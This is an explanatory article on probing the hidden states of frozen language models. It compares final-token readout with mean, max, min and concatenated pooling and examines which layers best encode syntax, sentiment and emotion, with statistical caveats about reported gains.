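# Reading task information from the intermediate layers of frozen language models, and the limits of the final token

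## What is a probe, and what does it read?

Probing is a method for finding out what information the internal vectors of a neural network carry. A language model turns a text into hundreds or thousands of vectors (lists of numbers) while predicting the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of those vectors and predicts a label that people gave the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's, which is why the model is called frozen. If the probe does well on new texts, the vectors contained information about the label in a form that a classifier of that type could use.

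Much of the research that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers* used probes to make opaque models easier to understand. Other researchers want a classifier that takes little compute. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attach probes to a model that is already answering users, so that a single run produces both the reply and a check for toxic requests. Both uses require choosing a readout, which consists of a layer, a token or set of tokens, and a type of classifier. Many researchers use the final token's vector to represent the whole text, a practice that Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trace through earlier work on truthfulness and factual knowledge.

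### From text to a grid of vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, often used in probing research, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and an English token averages 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

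Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Write h(l, i) for the hidden state of token i after layer l, with h(0, i) for its embedding. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer performs two additions:

m(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + attention[h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i)]

h(l, i) = m(l, i) + feed-forward[m(l, i)]

The attention step compares token i with itself and every earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of those tokens' transformed vectors to token i's vector. The feed-forward step works on each token separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another.

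Both steps add to the existing vector rather than replacing it. The running total for a token is its residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formalizes this idea in a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions.

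Attention in these models is causal, which means that it runs backwards only. In the text "great film .", the hidden state of "great" can never reflect the word "film", at any layer, while the state of the full stop can reflect both words. The final token is the only one with access to the entire input, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the natural place for any computation that depends on all of it. This is the main reason for reading from the final token. (BERT, an older model that also appears in the probing literature, attends in both directions, so the argument does not carry over to it.)

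After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The hidden states for one text form a grid of layers by tokens by dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With the embeddings counted as layer 0, a 20-token review produces 33 × 20 = 660 hidden states, or about 2.7 million numbers. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the smaller Llama-3.2 models as having 28 layers of 3,072 dimensions (3B) and 16 layers of 2,048 (1B). Hugging Face's standard software returns the hidden states as one array for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer (*Transformers documentation*). A probe on the final token at a single layer uses only one of the review's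 660 vectors.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no label is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total, w·h + b, to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the probability of, say, a positive review. A total of zero gives p = 0.5. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and only the position of h along that direction affects p. For Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model.

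With more than two labels, the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), where W contains a separate set of weights for each class. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses such a probe to classify individual tokens in a story, rather than whole texts, as time, space, causality, character or other.

To train a probe, a researcher runs each labelled text through the frozen model once and stores the hidden states. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to lower the average loss, which is −log p for a positive text and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, leaving the model unchanged. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) point out that this loss is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Storing the states also saves a lot of time. With one image model, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples a second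 through the network but read 6,000 a second from disk. Researchers report the probe's accuracy on texts held back from training.

Probes take little compute to train, so researchers normally train a new one at every layer and plot accuracy against layer number. This curve is called the layer profile. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is typical of current practice. It trains a single linear layer on averaged hidden states for 50 passes over the data, then records the layers where accuracy first reaches 60% and where it peaks.

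A probe may score well partly because it learned some of the task itself, which researchers check using control tasks with random labels. The model also may not use the information the probe finds. A poor score doesn't rule out that the information is in the vector, because a given type of classifier may extract much less than the vector contains. The part it can extract is called usable information.

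Probing differs from prompting and fine-tuning, the two more familiar ways of getting a label from a language model. Prompting puts the question in words and takes the answer from the next-token scores. This is in effect also a readout, but it always uses the last layer's vector at the final token, passed through the unembedding matrix. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until its output fits the labels, so its success is weaker evidence than a probe's about what information the vectors held before fine-tuning.

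Di Palma and colleagues compared prompting, probing and fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. When instructed to reply only 1 or 0, Llama-3.2-1B labelled 72.1% of the test sentences correctly, while the best probe on the same model reached 94.5%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.4% with the prompt and 96.1% with the best probe. A fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 Large, a much smaller model, scored 96.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on 6,920 labelled sentences while the prompt included none, and because each probe figure is the best of many combinations of layer, pooling and classifier. Part of the large gap at 1B, which mostly closes at 8B, probably comes from the small model's trouble following the instruction rather than from trouble with sentiment.

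### Turning many tokens into one vector

A text has as many hidden states per layer as it has tokens, and a linear probe takes one vector of fixed length. Something has to bridge the two. Final-token readout keeps the last state and drops the others. Pooling combines them all:

- Mean pooling averages each dimension over the tokens.
- Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, and min pooling the smallest.
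- Concatenation joins the mean, max and min vectors end to end, which gives a vector three times as long.

A toy model with two dimensions shows how much the choice between the mean and the final token can matter. Suppose the tokens "great", "film" and "." have the hidden states (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5) at some layer, and the probe has w = (3, 0) and b = 0. The mean is (0.67, 0.5), so w·h = 2 and p = 0.88. The final token gives w·h = 0 and p = 0.5. If "awful", at (−2, 0), replaces "great" and the other states stay the same, p falls to 0.12 for the mean but remains 0.5 for the final token.

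| Readout | "great film ." | p | "awful film ." | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| Mean | (0.67, 0.5) | 0.88 | (−0.67, 0.5) | 0.12 |
| Max | (2, 1) | 0.998 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Min | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (−2, 0) | 0.002 |

In practice, one would train separate weights for each readout, but no weights could distinguish the two texts from the final token, because its state is the same in both. With these weights, max pooling detects "great" and misses "awful", and min pooling does the reverse, which suggests why concatenation might help. Mean pooling detects both words, but its signal weakens in longer texts. If "great" were the only informative word among 30 tokens, the first dimension of the mean would shrink to 0.07 and p would fall to 0.55.

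The example guarantees its outcome by assuming that the full stop carries no sentiment. In a real model, attention may have copied the sentiment of "great" into the full stop before the probe reads it. How much it has copied must be measured by experiment, except at one layer, where the answer follows from the architecture alone.

### What layer 0 can and cannot contain

At layer 0 no attention has taken place, so each token's hidden state is just its entry in the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer transformer", a model that goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It cannot move information between tokens, so it can only predict the next token from the current one.

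A mean-pooled vector at layer 0 is a bag of words: it records which tokens occur and in what proportion, but not their order. A linear probe on it gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed score and averages the scores over the text, so "The plot is good, not bad" and "The plot is bad, not good" get the same score. Max and min pooling lose both the order of the words and how often each one occurs.

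A bag of words is still a good text classifier. The text-classification tool fastText works similarly, averaging word vectors and classifying the average linearly, and *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) calls it a "linear bag of words". *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, found that it matched deep networks on several tasks and questioned whether sentiment analysis was a suitable test of deep networks. A pooled probe at layer 0 should therefore score well above chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in which chance is 10%, a probe on the token embeddings scored 54.5%, and a conventional classifier on weighted word counts scored 54.6%. The best probe, at layer 11, scored 63.6%, so the words alone were enough for more than four fifths of its margin over chance.

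If every text ends in a full stop, the final token's hidden state at layer 0 is normally the same vector every time, so a probe on it can do no better than always guessing the more common label. If the texts end differently, the probe has a little more to use, since an exclamation mark may hint at enthusiasm. The vector also varies in models that add a position vector to each embedding at the start, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. In those models, the full stop's hidden state at layer 0 encodes its position, and therefore the length of the text. Llama 3 adds position information inside the attention step instead, so its layer 0 state doesn't include the text's length.

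Across layers, a final-token probe's accuracy therefore starts at chance and can rise only as attention brings in information from other tokens, while a pooled probe's accuracy starts at the level that word counts alone would give. The rise can be abrupt for single tokens. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports that single-token probes for four types of sentence construction were at or near chance (25%) at the first layer and above 90% from the second layer on.

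"Layer 0" does not always mean the embeddings. The emotion classifier that Di Palma and colleagues built on "layer 0" of an 8B model keeps 743 million parameters. About 525 million of these are in the embedding matrix, and the rest match the size of one complete layer, so their layer 0 comes after the first round of attention and is not a bag of words.

### Early history

According to Belinkov, perhaps the first studies of this kind appeared in 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with the hidden states of translation systems and with sentence vectors. Alain and Bengio arrived at the idea independently through image recognition. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in a network without disturbing it. On ResNet-50,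 an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block, and the fall was almost perfectly steady.

Those probes, however, predicted the same labels that the network had learned to output, and training such a network directly pushes its last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Training a language model to predict the next token puts no comparable pressure on its last layer to separate happy reviews from angry ones.

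In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that sentiment can become readable even in a network trained only to predict text. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that carries a single state forward through the text, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. A logistic regression on the network's final state, which has 4,096 units, classified 92.88% of reviews in the IMDB film-review set correctly. A threshold on one of those units, later known as the "sentiment neuron", classified 92.30% correctly. Holding that unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text made the new reviews mostly favourable or unfavourable. The method lost much of its advantage on longer documents, and Radford and colleagues suspected that the final state gave too much weight to the last few sentences.

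## Which layers are easiest to read?

The easiest layers to read depend on the label. Probes recover surface facts about a text, such as its length or the words in it, most easily from early layers. Labels that depend on grammar or meaning are usually easiest to read somewhere between the middle of the model and its last few layers. The last layer rarely gives the highest score, though it often comes very close. Recent studies give conflicting results on whether the exact middle is a good place to read.

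### Early evidence from BERT

Much of the older evidence comes from BERT, which learned mainly by filling in masked words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave probes access to all 24 layers of BERT-large at once, for eight tasks of labelling words and phrases. Each probe learned how much weight to place on each layer. In a second experiment, they gave the probes only the embeddings, then added one layer at a time and recorded how much each layer raised the score.

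Both measures placed the tasks in roughly the order that traditional language software followed. Parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them. The two measures gave different depths, though. For many tasks, most examples became predictable within the first seven layers, yet the learned weights were highest at layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early successes to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

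The order also holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers of the smaller BERT-base labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team, only after the probes had labelled Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Neither of these measures gives the accuracy at a single layer. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, supplied that for the 12 layers of BERT-base. They used ten tasks from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors, and read the hidden state of a marker that BERT places before the text. (Because BERT attends in both directions, this marker can take in the whole sentence.)

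| What the probe predicts | Type | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | Surface | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | Syntactic | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
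| Tense | Semantic | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | Semantic | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Singular or plural object | Semantic | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| Whether a random word replaced a noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | Semantic | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The figures support the claim about surface information well, but the line between syntax and meaning is much less clear. A syntactic task, detecting swapped words, peaks at layer 9, while a semantic one, telling whether the subject is singular or plural, peaks at layer 6. Only detecting a replaced word works best from the last layer.

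Jawahar and colleagues ran the same probes on a copy of BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the probe for sentence length scored 21.4 points higher on the random copy than on the trained model, so training had apparently made length harder to read there. They suggested that more complex information displaces such simple facts in a trained model.

### Thirty-two embedding tasks

BERT is small by current standards and doesn't generate text from left to right. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, extended the comparison to several kinds of model:

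- Pythia and Llama 3, which are causal language models.
- Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention.
- BERT.
- LLM2Vec, a family of language models whose developers altered them to attend in both directions.

They used each layer's output as text embeddings, with one vector per text, and scored it on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten of the tasks involve classification, nine rating how similar two sentences are, six clustering, four reranking search results and three deciding whether two texts match.

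Only the ten classification tasks involve training a probe. The other 22 use the vectors as they are and test whether texts with similar meanings lie close together. This is a stricter test because a similarity score counts every dimension, while a probe can give zero weight to dimensions unrelated to the label.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often around the middle of the model. Skean and colleagues say they averaged each text's token vectors to measure how diverse a layer's embeddings are, and they presumably did the same for the task scores. The result is therefore evidence about mean pooling and may not apply to probes on the final token.

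An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), gives figures for individual models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain | Tasks where the last layer was not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 points | 100% |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 points | 100% |

The figures in the right-hand column are close to what chance would produce, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If all 24 were equally good and only independent noise separated their scores, the last layer would still fail to score highest in 23 out of 24 tasks, or 95.8%. The size of the gains is stronger evidence, because gains of 3.5 or 4 points in an average over about 30 tasks are hard to attribute to noise. However, choosing the highest of many scores always inflates the gains a little.

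### What an average over tasks hides

An average across tasks can peak at a layer where few of the individual tasks do. In Jawahar and colleagues' BERT results, the average accuracy over ten tasks peaks at layer 6, exactly halfway through the model, at 75.1%, compared with 70.9% at the last layer. Only two of the ten tasks peak at layer 6, so the average makes the case for reading from the middle look clearer than it is.

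Two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, account for more than three quarters of the gap between layer 6 and layer 12. Without them, the average peaks at layer 9 instead, and its lead over the last layer shrinks to 2.5 points. The ten-task average is therefore of little use to someone who cares about the tense of a sentence and not its length.

The same caution applies to MTEB's average, which combines classification accuracies, clustering scores, and correlations between vector similarity and human ratings. These measures have different scales and change differently with depth. Nine of the 32 tasks measure sentence similarity. With a different mix of tasks, the average could peak at a different layer for the same models.

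### A dip in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a dip at about the depth where Skean and colleagues had found the best layers. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained specifically to produce embeddings.

One of their experiments measured how easily a probe can tell which token a hidden state started from. At each layer, the probe applies a linear map to the hidden state h:

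z = Wh + b

It then compares the direction of z with that of each of the model's token embeddings, and a softmax turns the similarities into token probabilities. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and a mild penalty keeps W from moving far from the identity. At layer 0 the task is trivial because the hidden state is the embedding itself.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then declined again near the last layer. So deeper layers do not steadily replace information about words with information about meaning.

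The middle layers did not make up for their lower accuracy on words with better accuracy on meaning. On MTEB's classification, retrieval, pair-matching and sentence-similarity tasks, scores rose through the early layers, fell or stalled at around 40–60% of the model's depth, then rose again to a peak in the last few layers, though not always the very last. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly. A probe for word senses, such as which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses, also did worse in the middle of Gemma 3, but its later layers never overtook the early ones.

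Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether similar wording could make texts with different meanings too close in the embeddings. Each test used three texts. In one example, the first is the start of a sentence about where Justin Fleming came from, the second paraphrases it, and the third keeps nearly all the wording of the first but names Andrew Durante instead. A layer passes if its embeddings of the two Fleming texts are closer to each other than either is to the embedding of the Durante text. With mean pooling, the pass rate of the general-purpose models often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. With the final token, it stayed level or rose slowly across the same layers. How the pass rate changes from layer to layer therefore depends partly on the pooling method as well as the model.

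Rizwan and colleagues agree with Skean and colleagues that the last layer is often not the best, but the two groups disagree about the middle layers. This might be because they used different models and only partly overlapping tasks. Rizwan and colleagues included retrieval and used three classification datasets, while Skean and colleagues used ten. Neither study isolates any of these factors, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

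### Newer and larger models

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of a set of language and vision models, and also found that the output of the last layer was seldom the best place to read. All of their tasks were classification, so these results are closer to ordinary probing than an average that includes clustering and similarity tasks is.

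The two studies also pooled differently. Odonnat and colleagues averaged only over the text's own tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the marker that opens the input. Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages over every position, so an unusual hidden state at an opening marker could distort their pooled vectors. This might account for some of the dip in the MTEB scores, but it couldn't account for the dip in token identity, which they measured one token at a time.

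For language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend reading the rescaled vector that enters the feed-forward step, at 60% of the model's depth. That fixed choice captured on average 86% of the gain available from searching every layer and every point within it. The full search gained substantially more than a search over layer outputs alone, so some layers that seem hard to read may be easier to read at a point other than their output.

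The layers that are easiest to read can differ between model families even when the method stays the same. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) builds sentence vectors from attention values (the transformed token vectors that the attention step adds together) instead of hidden states. In LLaMA-2 7B, scores mostly rose smoothly to peaks in the late-middle layers. In Qwen-3 8B, they rose, fell somewhat in the mid-to-late layers and rose again near the end on every type of task except classification.

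Prompting can also change which layer is easiest to read. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tests methods that wrap a sentence in a prompt asking the model to condense the sentence's meaning into the next word. On sentence similarity with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the last layer was again not the best, but the layer just before it usually was, or came very close. Presumably the prompt makes the model keep building up the sentence's meaning at the final token until almost the last layer.

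### Probing the final token

Much of the evidence so far relies on averages over tokens. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) probed only the final token, in three OPT models and three Pythia models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They used five of the SentEval tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used on BERT: sentence length, word content, swapped words, replaced words and swapped clauses. They trained each linear probe on 100,000 sentences, used another 10,000 to choose the best training pass, and tested it on a further 10,000.

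Accuracy on sentence length and word content dropped over the layers. The three tasks that need some grasp of structure or meaning peaked deeper in the model, close to the layer where the hidden states have their highest intrinsic dimension. This is an estimate of how many independent ways the states vary from text to text. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension differs a good deal between models:

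| Model | Layer with highest intrinsic dimension | Number of layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| OPT 1.3B | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OPT 13B | 25 | 40 | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| Pythia 410M | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 13 | 32 | 41% |

"The middle" therefore covers anything from a third to three quarters of the way through, and it comes later in OPT than in Pythia.

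These results show that a peak before the last layer can occur without mean pooling. Replaced words are easiest to read from intermediate layers in the causal models, but from the last layer in BERT. The next token, however, is easiest to read from a causal model's last layer. When Cheng and colleagues trained linear maps to predict it from each layer, the error kept falling through to the last layer in all six language models.

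The drop in word content is compatible with the partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues saw, because the two probes measure different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the final token's state shows which word occurred somewhere in the sentence. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether each token's state shows what that same token was. The first could become harder to read while the second becomes easier.

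### Curves that level off

For many labels, accuracy rises with depth and then levels off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts texts into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that teachers use. Probes on the earliest layers already scored well above the 16.7% expected by chance, because particular words indicate the level. Accuracy rose further in later layers and then held steady.

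The pattern also appears in a much larger model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains probes to identify prompts that trigger an unusual mode of response in a 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probes models of 4 to 31 billion parameters for whether a mathematical problem has a solution. Most of the performance curves peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at layer 16 for LLaMA-8B and layer 18 for Qwen-4B, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

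The last layer did best in a few models that aren't ordinary language models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its topic probes did best at the last layer of a 12-layer model, but peaked a few layers earlier in two larger models. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compares models trained to retrieve images of documents. One of them, jina-embeddings-v4, scored 89.40 at its last layer, more than 2.5 points above any earlier layer tested. Another, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28. Training a model to produce embeddings at its last layer can evidently make that layer the best, but doesn't always.

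### What "best layer" means on a flat curve

One layer can score highest even when the differences between layers are trivial. In BERT, accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12. On a test set of 10,000 sentences, the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 0.3 points, and that of the difference between two layers is about 0.4 points if their errors are independent. Layer 9's half-point lead over the lowest of these layers is therefore only slightly larger than one standard error, which is far too little evidence to conclude that BERT stores tense there.

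*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains small neural-network probes to detect false answers. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three natural-language datasets, probes on Llama did best at layers 14, 15 and 17. On a synthetic dataset, the best layer was 28, but only because several late layers scored a perfect 1.000 and the choice between them was arbitrary.

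Choosing the layer with the best test score also overstates how well the probe will do on new data, because that score is partly luck. Odonnat and colleagues therefore call such gains "oracle" and treat them as upper bounds. It is fairer to choose the layer on one part of the data and report its accuracy on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) does this with 12 layers per model and finds that the best layer's test score overstates accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. A correction of that size could remove most of a 2-point gain, but would barely affect the 26.7-point fall in sentence-length accuracy after BERT's third layer.

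The gain also depends on whether each task gets its own best layer. In Jawahar and colleagues' data, using layer 6 for all ten tasks beats the last layer by 4.3 points on average. Picking the best layer for each task raises the gain to 7.4 points. The larger figure is relevant when a probe can be tuned for each label, and the smaller one when only a single vector can be stored per text.

When an accuracy curve is flat, its width is more informative than its peak. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports both the peak and the share of layers with an accuracy of at least 60%. Another useful measure is the range of layers whose accuracy is indistinguishable from that of the best layer. If only the probe's label is needed, the earliest layer in that range has a practical advantage, because the computation can stop there. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reading at layer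 36 instead of layer 76 would skip 40 layers of computation and lower accuracy by at most a few points.

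## Where do probes find sentiment and emotion in a language model?

Probes can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones at almost any depth of a language model. In the larger Llama models, they do about as well after a few layers as halfway through. The best layer for detecting emotions such as anger or fear varies much more, from the first layer to about three quarters of the way through the model, depending on the texts, the source of the labels and whether the probe reads one token or all of them.

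### A search through three Llama models

Di Palma and colleagues looked for sentiment and emotion in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three sets of film reviews and one set of tweets:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review excerpts | Positive, negative | 6,920 | 1,821 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review excerpts | Positive, negative | 8,530 | 1,066 |
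| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Emotion | Tweets | Joy, sadness, anger, fear, love, surprise | 6,000 | 2,000 |

SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes draw on the same collection of excerpts, so similar results on the two are weak confirmation. Di Palma and colleagues kept only relatively short IMDB reviews, the longest of which is about twice as long as the longest tweet.

They tried six ways of turning a layer's hidden states into one vector. Five were the final token and mean, max, min and concatenated pooling. They call the sixth attention mean pooling, although it uses neither the model's attention nor any trained weights. It takes a(i), the average of the numbers in token i's hidden state h(i), and computes a weighted sum over the tokens:

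pooled vector = Σ softmax(a)(i) · h(i)

Tokens with higher averages therefore get more weight. If all the averages are close to zero, the weights are nearly equal and the result is almost the plain mean. That would explain why this method and mean pooling both score 94.50% on SST-2 in the 1B model.

Each vector then went to twelve classifiers. Two were linear: logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The rest were a non-linear SVM, a nearest-neighbour method, naive Bayes, four methods based on decision trees and three neural networks. Across all 32 layers of the 8B model, this makes 32 × 6 × 12 = 2,304 readouts per dataset.

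When the probes used only the final token, logistic regression and both types of SVM did best on the film reviews, at around 90% in the middle layers of all three models. On the tweets, the linear SVM did best, at about 70% in the early layers. More elaborate classifiers added little, so a weighted sum could recover most of what these probes could extract from the final token.

Pooling did better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The last column below divides each gap by its standard error, treating the two probes' errors as independent:

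| Model | Dataset | Best pooled readout | Best final-token readout | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SST-2 | 94.50% (layer 10) | 93.52% (layer 8) | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 1B | Rotten Tomatoes | 89.39% (layer 8) | 87.89% (layer 8) | 1.50 | 1.1 |
| 1B | IMDB | 94.00% (layer 8) | 90.09% (layer 8) | 3.91 | 8.6 |
| 1B | Emotion | 78.80% (layers 1 and 10) | 68.30% (layer 7) | 10.50 | 7.6 |
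| 3B | SST-2 | 95.94% (layer 5) | 95.22% (layer 13) | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 3B | Rotten Tomatoes | 90.90% (layer 3) | 89.49% (layer 13) | 1.41 | 1.1 |
| 3B | IMDB | 95.23% (layer 4) | 91.77% (layer 13) | 3.46 | 8.3 |
| 3B | Emotion | 82.20% (layer 1) | 69.40% (layer 4) | 12.80 | 9.6 |
| 8B | SST-2 | 96.05% (layer 3) | 95.33% (layer 14) | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 92.03% (layers 9 and 14) | 91.83% (layer 14) | 0.20 | 0.2 |
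| 8B | IMDB | 95.79% (layer 4) | 92.73% (layer 11) | 3.06 | 7.8 |
| 8B | Emotion | 86.85% (layer 0) | 68.85% (layer 4) | 18.00 | 14.0 |

### Which gaps are larger than sampling error?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 8B model on SST-2, this is just under 0.5 points for each probe and about 0.7 points for the difference between them. The 0.72-point gap is therefore about what chance alone might produce.

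However, both probes classified the same texts, which can make the comparison more precise. The pooled probe made 72 mistakes and the final-token probe made 85, a difference of 13. The standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of the number of texts that exactly one probe got right. The difference would reach two standard errors only if both probes misclassified at least 58 of the same texts, or about four fifths of the pooled probe's mistakes. That much overlap is possible, but the published accuracies don't show how many mistakes the probes shared.

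The pooled readouts also had more chances to produce a high score. Their best score comes from five pooling methods and the final-token score from one, so in the 8B model the best of 1,920 pooled readouts is compared with the best of 384 final-token readouts. Di Palma and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing between readouts. If they chose by test accuracy, chance would raise the best pooled score more than the best final-token score.

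All six gaps on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes favour pooling, but they are far from six independent results, because the three models were tested on the same texts and the two datasets share a source. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found similarly small differences in three other comparisons. Mean pooling raised the sentiment score by 0.006 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

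Sampling error can't explain the gaps on IMDB and Emotion. Even a generous correction for choosing the best of many readouts would remove only a small part of an 18-point lead. Text length can't be the whole reason, because the tweets are short and show the largest gap, though the IMDB gap is consistent with the final token retaining less information about longer texts.

### The plateau behind "mid-layer" sentiment

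Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent positive and negative sentiment best, but their table of top results suggests a wider range. In the 8B model, a logistic regression on concatenated vectors scored 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one review out of 1,821. On IMDB, layer 4 got two more reviews right than layer 16 out of 7,000, and on Rotten Tomatoes layers 9 and 14 tied. The 3B model's layers 4 and 14 differed by about one IMDB review.

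Their layer 0 is the output of the first layer, so layer 3 comes after only four of the 8B model's 32 layers. With a pooled readout, accuracy therefore seems to level off about an eighth of the way through the model and stay level until at least the middle, which makes the exact location of the peak uninformative. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which compares 617 layer profiles from many models and tasks, also records the earliest layer that comes close to the best score. For the 8B model on SST-2, that would probably be layer 3 or earlier, even if a slightly different test set moved the peak to layer 14.

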